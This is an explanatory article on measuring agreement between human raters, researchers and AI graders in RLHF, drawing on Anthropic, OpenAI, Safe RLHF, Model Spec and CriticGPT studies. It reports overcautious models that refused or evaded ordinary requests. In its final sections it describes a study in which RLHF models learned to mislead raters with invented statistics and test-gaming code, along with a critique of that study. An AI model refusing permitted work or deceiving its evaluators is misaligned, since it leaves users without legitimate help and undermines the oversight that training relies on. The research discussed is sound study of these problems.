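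If raters accepted dead links and researchers objected, the low match rate would be the raters' fault, because anyone can check a link. Subtler errors are harder to catch. Asked about the origin of the word "gaol", Anthropic's final model gave a plausible answer with small errors in the Old French and Latin forms, which Bai and colleagues thought most readers would need a reference book to notice. A researcher labeling quickly could miss such errors as easily as a rater, and the match rate would then be high because both had missed them. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback stops penalizing errors properly once they become subtle enough, and that it may not be the best way to train a model to be honest.

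### How asking about harm produced evasive models

Anthropic's red-teaming data had another problem that researchers could not have found by checking their agreement with the raters. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure.

This was partly because the researchers told red-teamers to pick the more harmful response, to explore how badly the model could behave. The conversation then continued from that response, so it usually got worse with each step. The reward model learned to score the less harmful response higher, but after the first message, its training data rarely included a good way to handle a harmful request. It mostly contained bad responses paired with less bad ones.

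A flat refusal is almost always less harmful than the alternative, and a model can learn to refuse just by recognizing harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. During training, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the range in the raters' data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

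The researchers would have preferred a model that acted like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the user to give it up. To teach this, they would have needed raters to pick the best response to a harmful request. In early versions, they had asked red-teamers to choose the less harmful response, but some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and made mistakes.

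A researcher given the same two responses and the same question as a rater would probably have chosen the same response as more harmful, so the agreement rate would have been high. The model would still have become evasive, because raters were asked which response was more harmful, while the researchers also cared about how helpful a refusal was.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described the evasive behaviour as a problem and attributed it to raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the raters had been following Anthropic's instructions. In the new project, Anthropic trained the model on harmlessness labels from an AI system that applied written principles, aiming for an assistant that would engage with such requests and explain its objections.

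The researchers also changed their instructions to human raters. They told raters comparing the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so a refusal that would once have counted in a model's favour could now lose to a response that engaged with the user. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues give this change as the reason the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not have a larger lead in harmlessness over the purely helpful one.

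The researchers also wrote 217 harder comparisons for their own test, mostly about subtle kinds of harm, because the latest models were choosing correctly on well over 90% of the original 221. In some of the new comparisons, the evasive response was the wrong answer. The researchers acknowledged that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts but considered it a problem because it made the model less transparent and less helpful. This was a choice about values, and raters could not have known about it until the instructions changed.

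### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether 63% agreement is poor depends on what the raters were supposed to contribute. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes raters' possible roles by asking why a developer should accept a rater's judgement, especially in cases of disagreement.

Raters who extend the designers' judgement try to answer as the designers would if they had time to label everything. If the designers think such a rater has chosen wrongly, they have no reason to keep the rater's choice.

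Raters who provide evidence know or represent something the designers should learn from. If it is a fact, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct, the developer should look for people with relevant knowledge. Raters who show what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members find a word offensive, need no expertise but should be representative of that community.

Raters with authority help decide how the model should behave, and the developer has a reason to comply even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne doesn't think anyone acquires this authority just by taking a labelling job. He suggests that a group could have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to accept their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

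| Role | What the raters should do | What a mismatch with a researcher means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Choose as the designers would | The rater has made a mistake or the instructions are unclear |
| Evidence about facts | Report what they know | At least one of the two is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | Express or report its views | The researcher may not share the community's views |
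| Authority | Decide on the public's behalf | The researcher has been outvoted |

Agreement with researchers directly measures how well raters are doing their job only in the case of extension. Coyne thinks agreement among raters is also useful for evidence about facts, since people who know the answer should converge on it. He advises against using either measure for community preferences or authority, because people may legitimately disagree about them.

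Researchers' labels can still be a good test of factual evidence if the researchers know the facts, as in OpenAI's mathematics project, but any other competent mathematician's labels would have worked just as well.

A developer can also want raters to extend its judgement when that judgement is to defer to someone else. If a company wants its model to follow its users' views, a rater who understands the users better than the researchers do carries out the company's wishes by disagreeing with the researchers. Coyne recognizes this exception to his general rule that a project should not combine extension with evidence. Such a project should choose raters for their ability to judge what users want, and selecting them for agreement with the researchers could screen out the best ones.

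### Do the published projects fit these roles?

Coyne classifies all three OpenAI projects as extension. The classification is most convincing for the 2020 summaries, because the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained, tested and fired raters accordingly. The 2019 project also aimed at extension but had no reliable way to enforce it, because Scale mainly checked freelancers against other raters.

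InstructGPT is harder to classify. Coyne relies partly on the statement that OpenAI was "aligning to our preferences", which he takes to describe the project's purpose. But the statement comes from a list of everyone who had influenced the model, and OpenAI's stated aim was for the model to do what users intended. The hiring tests fit extension, while that aim fits Coyne's exception, in which the designers themselves want to follow someone else's wishes.

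Coyne also criticizes InstructGPT for mixing roles, and sees both the flagging test and the self-assessment as signs that OpenAI wanted evidence. The criticism is correct, but OpenAI looked for evidence only in the self-assessment, since the researchers scored the flagging test against their own labels.

His classification of Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence fits how the researchers chose and instructed raters, but their reasons were partly practical. They had found label checks hard to adapt to conversations and expected to develop better ones later. They also said their goal was to test training techniques, which did not require deciding whose idea of helpfulness was right.

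The researchers called the 63% match rate "poor", which makes sense only if their choices had some claim to be correct. But they thought researchers should not decide alone how an assistant should behave. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create the training data, under a structure that gave more of society a say. That proposal is closer to the third role, authority. The project therefore had features of all three roles, although Anthropic did not build the organization that authority would require.

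Coyne complains that Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, a workplace chat service, and so diluted the raters' independent judgement with their own. The facts support him, as Bai and colleagues were in daily contact with their regular raters and advised them on difficult cases. They went further in the detailed instructions, where they labelled example responses as good or terrible and explained why.

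Much of this guidance concerned honesty, though, and the researchers knew things about the model that raters could not easily find out, such as that it could not search the web or look up current air fares. Raters needed this information to judge well. The researchers would have had no such advantage in advising raters on whether a joke was too offensive. Coyne is right that the researchers influenced the raters, but Bai and colleagues don't say how many of the hard cases were of each kind, so it is unclear how much this damaged the value of the raters' judgments as evidence.

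More broadly, Coyne criticizes instructions that name a value without saying whose view of it to apply. A rater told to pick the more "helpful" response might follow company policy, personal taste or a guess about other people's taste. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters in RLHF projects often disagree with each other.

### Asking for opinions or for a rule

An earlier experiment supports him, although it concerned hate speech and not conversations with an assistant. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, people give their own opinions, so the labels show how opinions vary. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies one view, which the developer sets out in written guidelines.

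In prescriptive labelling, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. In descriptive labelling, it may be what the project set out to find, and the developer can't use it to identify raters who are doing a bad job. Röttger and colleagues argue that projects which don't choose between the two approaches end up with data that neither captures people's different views nor reflects one view consistently.

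To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked people in the descriptive group whether they personally felt a post was hateful. They asked the prescriptive group whether it met the criteria for hate speech and gave them detailed guidelines. The control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

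| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed no more often than the people who gave their own opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own views even if the question implies a standard. Anthropic's raters were in a similar position for most of their choices. They had advice about honesty and some worked examples, but the researchers largely left them to use their own intuitions about what counted as helpful or harmful.

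The kappa values use a different chance baseline from the 0.26 that corresponds to Anthropic's 63%, so they are not comparable with it. With the two-way baseline used for comparisons, the descriptive group's 74% would correspond to 0.48.

By these definitions, Anthropic's data did not fully fit either kind of project. The instructions were too open for the labels to express one view. The labels also could not show how people's views differed, because each comparison normally had one label and about 20 people had supplied most of the labels. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion on a single example takes dozens or even hundreds of people from the population of interest. The reward model combined the raters' choices into one score for each response, which hid any remaining differences between raters.

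The researchers still trained a better assistant on this data, so labels with middling agreement can be useful for training. The raters strongly preferred the trained models to the original one. The largest models also improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and does not depend on these raters' opinions. Bai and colleagues noted that they got these results without sophisticated quality controls. They did not train a second model on filtered labels, so the effect of filtering is unknown.

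Detailed guidelines would probably have raised the 63% if researchers and raters had both followed them. In the hate-speech experiment, such guidelines raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. But the prescriptive group might well have agreed just as often with a bad definition of hate speech, because its members were asked only to apply the definition.

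## Written rules and AI graders checked against researchers' labels

OpenAI wrote detailed guidelines for its own safety data, then began using language models, called AI graders, to apply them in place of paid raters. Researchers still label a small set of examples, called a gold set, and treat those labels as correct when they check the grader. In OpenAI's best-documented case, the grader matched the researchers on about 94% of labels, compared with 77% for the company's human raters on summaries. But the grader's questions were much easier, and the match rate did not test whether the rules were good.

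### Auditing the labels for a content filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. Paid raters labelled the training examples, and OpenAI's own auditors checked some of the labels. Vague instructions had forced raters to rely on their own judgement, which made the labels inconsistent. The team therefore held regular sessions to calibrate raters on borderline cases and on cases where they and the auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

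The plain agreement rate was almost useless here because undesired content was so rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a rater who never flagged self-harm would have matched a perfect auditor on 99.96% of them. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten examples that raters had flagged and ten that the classifier considered more likely than not to be undesired. They calculated an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean, 2pr/(p + r), of precision p (the share of the rater's flags that the auditors confirmed) and recall r (the share of the undesired examples that the rater flagged).

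Suppose the auditors confirm 14 of a rater's 16 flags across the 20 examples and find one undesired example that the rater missed. Precision is 14/16, recall is 14/15 and F1 is 0.90. If the rater had missed one of those 14 as well, F1 would have been 0.87, so a score from a single audit is only a rough guide.

The audit also doesn't catch content that a rater missed and the classifier scored low, because that content is in neither group of ten. The classifier learned from the raters' labels, so it is likely to miss the same kinds of content. As a second check, the team trained one model on each half of the data, used each to label the other half, and looked for labels that the models contradicted. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of these labels were wrong, raters relabelled all of them. This catches occasional slips but not mistakes that raters made consistently, because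 those would be in both halves and both models would learn them.

### Separate questions for helpfulness and safety

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Safe RLHF*, because a single overall preference forces each rater to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, while another gives a complete, well-organized answer. Raters can easily agree that the first is safer and the second does more of what the user asked, but they are less likely to agree on which is better overall.

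The researchers had raters label responses from the same round of training in two ways, with separate questions about helpfulness and safety and with a single overall preference. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% on the single preference. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions but under 80% of those from the single question.

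The approval rate that Dai and colleagues describe as agreement between raters and researchers cannot be the kind of agreement rate that OpenAI and Anthropic measured. If raters agree with each other 69% of the time, the inequality in the first section limits their chance-corrected agreement with researchers to √0.38, or 0.62, even if the researchers never disagree among themselves. That corresponds to a raw rate of 81%, well short of 90%. The researchers probably judged whether each rater's label was acceptable, which is a much easier test to pass than independently choosing the same response. The inspection may also have included easier labels, such as whether a single response was safe. The drop from 90% to below 80% is still evidence that separate questions helped, but neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's 63%.

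Someone still has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. In this project the researchers did so by choosing a threshold for the average harm score, and the training algorithm raised the helpfulness score while keeping harm below that threshold. The raters no longer disagreed about the trade-off because they weren't asked about it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also recommends separating the questions, but adds that the developer should decide for each one whether it wants raters to extend its own judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority. By that standard, the threshold is a decision about how the model should behave, and outsiders might have a better claim than the researchers to make it.

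### Vague instructions and a hotline number

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that undesired behaviour can arise when instructions to raters are "underspecified". The model might give advice on committing a crime or become too cautious. An early version of GPT-4, for example, declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes because it had been "programmed" not to help people obtain harmful products.

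To correct this, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a grader. It received a response and a human-written rubric, and sorted the response into a category such as a refusal in the desired style, a rambling or evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The training algorithm then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) developed this method further at OpenAI. Their paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gives a clearer example of what goes wrong with vague instructions. When raters ranked responses to people who mentioned self-harm, some preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Their choice was understandable, because a phone number seems like what a person in crisis needs. An American researcher might well have made the same choice, and the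 agreement check would then have missed the problem.

### Twenty-one yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues started with a written policy that sorted requests by topic and assigned a type of response to each. Under this policy, the model should comply with safe requests, give a brief "hard refusal" to requests for criminal advice, and give a gentler "soft refusal" to people who express a wish to harm themselves. The policy was a simplified example for the experiment. The researchers assumed that the relevant people had already discussed and agreed on it, and did not address how to write a good policy.

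They then broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides resources". Rules specify which propositions should be true for each type of response. An ideal hard refusal apologizes, says that the model cannot help and adds nothing else. An ideal soft refusal acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek professional help, preferably without giving specific resources. This preference deals with the hotline problem by discouraging all phone numbers, including the right one for the user's country.

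The grader reads a response and answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses the probability it assigns to "yes". Some of these probabilities are also multiplied together to estimate how likely the response is to belong to a class such as "ideal" or "disallowed". If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are all these numbers, the total reward for a response is:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

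The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on raters' choices about harmless requests. To find the weights w, the researchers had a model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and people did not label any of them. For every pair in which the rules rank one response higher, the fitting procedure adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one), which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

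The researchers' judgement shaped the rules and a gold set of 518 responses, for which they marked each relevant proposition true or false. They ran the grader on the gold set, looked at its mistakes, rewrote its prompts by hand and repeated the process. This is similar to correcting a trainee rater, except that the new instructions apply to every label at once. When the instructions for human raters change, the developer may have to throw out old data or collect it again.

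### How closely the grader matched the researchers

The largest grader, similar in size to GPT-4, matched the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time. Three smaller graders matched them 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% of the time. The 93.6% figure is an unweighted average over all 21 propositions, and the rates for individual propositions vary widely.

| Proposition | Largest grader's match with researchers |
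|---|---|
| Uses threatening language | 99.6% |
| Provides resources | 94.0% |
| Contains judgmental language | 91.2% |
| Suggests specific solutions | 86.2% |
| Gives a complete and accurate answer | 82.9% |

The last proposition is harder to grade than one about apologies because the grader has to know whether an answer is right. The first, about threats, seems easy because the correct label was nearly always "no". The smallest grader was right about threats only 2.9% of the time, which would make sense if it nearly always answered "yes". If so, a grader that always answered "no" would score about 97%, so 99.6% is less impressive than it looks. Markov and colleagues had raised the same problem with rare content two years earlier.

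The 93.6% also seems to include the examples that the researchers used to improve the prompts. They list 351 of the 518 responses as training examples and 167 as test examples, but the published rates fit the full set. For the propositions about threats, insults and the AI referring to itself in the third person, which apply only to refusals, the largest grader's scores are exactly 249, 248 and 240 out of 250. The full set contains 250 refusals, only 95 of which are test examples.

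The margins of error for some propositions are also too small. The largest grader's scores for several propositions about soft refusals, including "provides resources" and "suggests specific solutions", match whole-number counts out of 116. With 116 examples, the standard error for "suggests specific solutions" would be about 3.2 points, but the published margin is 1.5.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence about the hotline problem. For "provides resources", a match means that the grader and the researchers agree on whether a response contains something like a phone number. The researchers made the rule that makes a phone number undesirable, and nobody tested it. A crisis counsellor might think a user in the United States is better off with the hotline's number than with general encouragement to seek help.

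### Comparison with raters' data

The researchers compared a model with no safety training, a model trained on raters' choices on safety-related requests, and a model trained with the rule-based rewards. They judged the responses themselves, without seeing which model had written each.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
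| Raters' safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model's lead of 5.4 points over the model trained on raters' data is well outside the margins of error, but its lead of 1.3 points over the model with no safety training is not. F1 gives safety and helpfulness equal weight, which a developer worried mainly about dangerous answers might not want. The judges were members of the team and knew the policy extremely well, so the result shows which model best followed the rules as their authors understood them.

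The comparison does not show that raters judged less accurately than the grader. The raters had worked on similar data for months with detailed guidelines, but the first model trained on their data refused every safe request in the test. The researchers traced this to the mix of examples. Raters had to collect four varied responses to each prompt, but the instructions did not say how often the responses to a safe prompt should include an unnecessary refusal, which raters would rank low. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained the model again. The table shows this corrected version.

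All of those raters' choices could have matched the researchers' own. An agreement rate is calculated one comparison at a time, so it cannot show that the dataset lacks a kind of comparison the model needs. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader scores whatever the model writes during training, including unnecessary refusals. The researchers would have had to ask raters the same 21 questions to find out whether the grader judges better than raters, and they do not report doing so.

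### Mistakes that a grader repeats

An AI grader is cheap and can label the same response again at any time, so a developer can check it throughout training, which OpenAI could not do with its raters in 2019. A majority vote helps when raters make different mistakes, but a single grader asked three times will mostly repeat the same mistake. If the grader misses a certain kind of judgmental remark, it will miss it in every response, and training may make such remarks more common.

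Mu and colleagues recognized a related risk in their own evaluation, since the automatic tests used the same grader prompts as the training. They therefore also used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from another developer, on responses to unsafe requests from real conversations. Both methods ranked the three models in the same order. For the model without safety training, though, the grader judged 69% of responses free of disallowed content, while Llama Guard 2 judged 86% free of it. Part of that gap may come from the tools' different policies, so it doesn't measure either tool's error rate.

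Tuning on a small gold set can also make a grader look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 gold examples, each version has a true accuracy of 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The best version will score about 95% on average, by luck. Versions of the same prompt make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the team can avoid it only by measuring the final version on examples it has not used for tuning.

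Testing a grader on new examples labelled by the same people doesn't rule out that it has learned their mistakes. If two researchers agree on 90% of yes-or-no labels, the ceiling described in the section on Reddit summaries is about 95%, and a grader tuned to reach 99% has learned one researcher's mistakes. Mu and colleagues do not report how often two researchers gave the same label, so the 93.6% could be at the ceiling or well below it.

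### How much 100 gold examples can show

If a grader matches the researchers on 90 of 100 gold examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points. The 95% interval for its long-run agreement rate runs from about 83% to 94%. If only ten of the examples concern self-harm and the grader matches the researchers on nine of them, the interval for self-harm runs from about 60% to 98%.

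Suppose also that two researchers agree with each other on 92 of the 100 examples. The grader appears to be two points worse than a person, but the standard error of that difference is about four points if we treat the two rates as independent. So the grader could easily be better than the second researcher. Cutting the standard error to one point would take about 1,600 examples, each labelled by two researchers, which is three times as many examples as OpenAI's gold set and twice the labelling for each.

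*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test for language models, uses a small version of this design. Two physicians and an AI grader each mark the same 50 randomly selected cases against written criteria. The researchers compare the physicians with each other to see how hard the marking is and to set a baseline for the grader. They average two F1 scores, one for criteria that a response meets and one for those it fails, so a grader cannot do well just by always giving the more common answer. With only 50 cases, a simple match rate of 90% would have a standard error of about four points, so a small gap between the grader and the physicians would mean very little.

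### Graders compared with working professionals

OpenAI checked another grader against people outside the company. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a report or a set of slides. Experts in each occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without labels showing who had made it, and took over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also trained an AI grader to make the same choices on a published subset of 220 tasks.

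The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI emphasizes that this gap is only five points. Correcting for chance widens it to 0.10, with rates of 0.32 and 0.42 if each comparison is treated as a two-way choice. Under the shared-target formula, an expert would pick the better piece of work about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. A flawless grader would therefore agree with an expert about 82% of the time, 16 points more than this grader did.

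Experienced professionals who spent an hour on each comparison agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters did on Reddit summaries. This does not show that expertise is useless, because the professionals' tasks were far more complex and they considered style and layout as well as accuracy. But one expert's choice is a noisy standard, just like one researcher's.

An overall match rate can also hide a bias that changes which model wins. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy. A grader that undervalued layout could lower Claude's score on many tasks while the grader's agreement with the experts fell by only a point or two. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and describe the grader as experimental. Because they compare the grader with outside experts, it at least would not get a higher match rate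 for sharing the researchers' own tastes.

### Three judges applying the same rules

The propositions in rule-based rewards are narrow because Mu and colleagues found that language models answer specific questions more accurately than broad ones. Developers also write much longer documents about how their models should behave, and some of their rules are hard to turn into yes-or-no questions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and other organizations tested how consistently three AI models could apply one of these documents, OpenAI's public Model Spec.

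The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used the full Model Spec to decide whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied.

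| Judges | Same verdict | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

The last column shows the agreement expected by chance, estimated from how often each judge flagged a response as non-compliant or ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 across all three judges.

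Claude was stricter than o3, flagging 48.1% of responses compared with o3's 35.5%, but this explains only some of their disagreement. The two judges disagreed on 32.5% of responses, so about 22% must have been flagged only by Claude and about 10% only by o3.

The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules rather than from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 rated the response acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. In another, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini rated the refusal acceptable as polite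 pushback in the user's interest, but Claude judged that the model should have helped because the Model Spec allows users to transform their own content.

Both readings are defensible in each case, so the written rules don't fully record what OpenAI wants. The rules can also be too coarse. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges marked all the responses as compliant.

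These rates probably overstate how often the judges would disagree about ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The measured rate of rule-breaking also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models were counted as breaking the rules 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. A compliance rate from a single grader therefore depends partly on which grader the developer chose.

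Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find rules that need clearer definitions or more examples, much as OpenAI used its calibration sessions with raters in 2022. OpenAI could settle the Holocaust request by choosing a preferred answer and adding both to the Model Spec, and the judges would probably then agree. The researchers did not ask the people who wrote the Model Spec to judge the 5,000 responses, so nobody knows whether two of them would agree more often than the AI judges did.

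## Tests of the researchers' own judgement

Most of the checks described so far treat the researchers' labels as correct, so they cannot show when those labels are wrong. To find such errors, a developer needs a more reliable source of answers. In 2024, OpenAI paid people to insert bugs into code so that it would know which errors were there, and another team compared raters under a time limit with people who had none. In both studies, competent people missed many errors. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in tests but some of its expert testers had doubted, and withdrew it within days. This is good evidence for the experts' judgement, although an agreement rate doesn't measure the way they reached it.

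### Planted bugs

OpenAI wanted to help raters judge code written by ChatGPT, because the mistakes were becoming harder to spot. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. To train and test it on code with known faults, the researchers paid raters to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

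Raters also ran an AI critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they said it made the bugs harder to find for both the critic and "the research team". They did not publish how many bugs they found themselves, so this remark is the only indication of how well they would have done.

McAleese and colleagues did test the raters, who came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training labels and had a median of five years' experience with Python. The raters could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the raters did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some of the bugs were also hard to find, and some raters didn't know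 the Python libraries in the code. A machine learning expert who didn't know a library would have had the same trouble.

Other raters started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that people with this help outperform people without it 60% of the time. That figure is roughly how often another rater preferred an assisted review to an unassisted one, where 50% would mean no difference. The code in these comparisons contained natural bugs that an earlier rater had already caught, so the figure doesn't measure how well assisted raters find natural bugs that everyone had missed.

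### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues then looked for errors that raters had missed in real training data. They ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that one rater had marked "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged answers marked flawless without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

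A developer who compared the first raters with a second group would therefore have found that they agreed on nearly all of these answers, and might have concluded that the data was clean. Researchers judging without the critic might well have agreed with the raters too.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the 24% is a share of the answers CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general. If CriticGPT flagged half of the answers rated flawless, at least 12% of all such answers had a serious problem, twice the share the second rater found. If it flagged a fifth, the problems it found affected about 5% of the total, no more than the second rater found. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share it flagged, so we know that it found hundreds of errors but not how common errors were.

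The 24% also depends on the reviewers being right. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about a bug CriticGPT imagined, and McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent ones of its own. Nobody had planted bugs in the flawless answers, so there was no known bug to check the reviewers' judgements against.

### Choosing between a correct and an incorrect program

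In a smaller experiment, automatic tests decided which answer was right. The researchers collected difficult programming problems, each with two solutions written by a model, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to say which was correct and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve it.

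McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one, while the critic had only one attempt at each. In a later post on code review, OpenAI reported that a dedicated reviewer caught more bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole codebase and run the code.

This experiment would be easy to repeat with researchers in place of raters. It would show how often researchers pick the wrong program, which their agreement with other researchers could not show.

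### Raters against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. A group of three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

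For the reading task, 35 Upwork raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each output.

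The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments or a general one built from public votes on chatbot responses.

| | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
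| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

The raters made an effort. The readers used the full three minutes with both the earlier and the trained model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained reading model was better at inventing statistics and choosing quotations to support a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed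 58% of the official tests but failed the first test its rater tried.

### A dispute over the training

The raters' errors are real, but there is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would have produced such misleading outputs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens before showing them to the reading model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The reading model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not depend on correctness, so it is unsurprising that it learned to give answers that sounded correct.

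They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. With the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the setup.

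*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply by Wen and colleagues. They wrote that popular training software often shortens texts in this way, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long document. They stood by their claim that the model's behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

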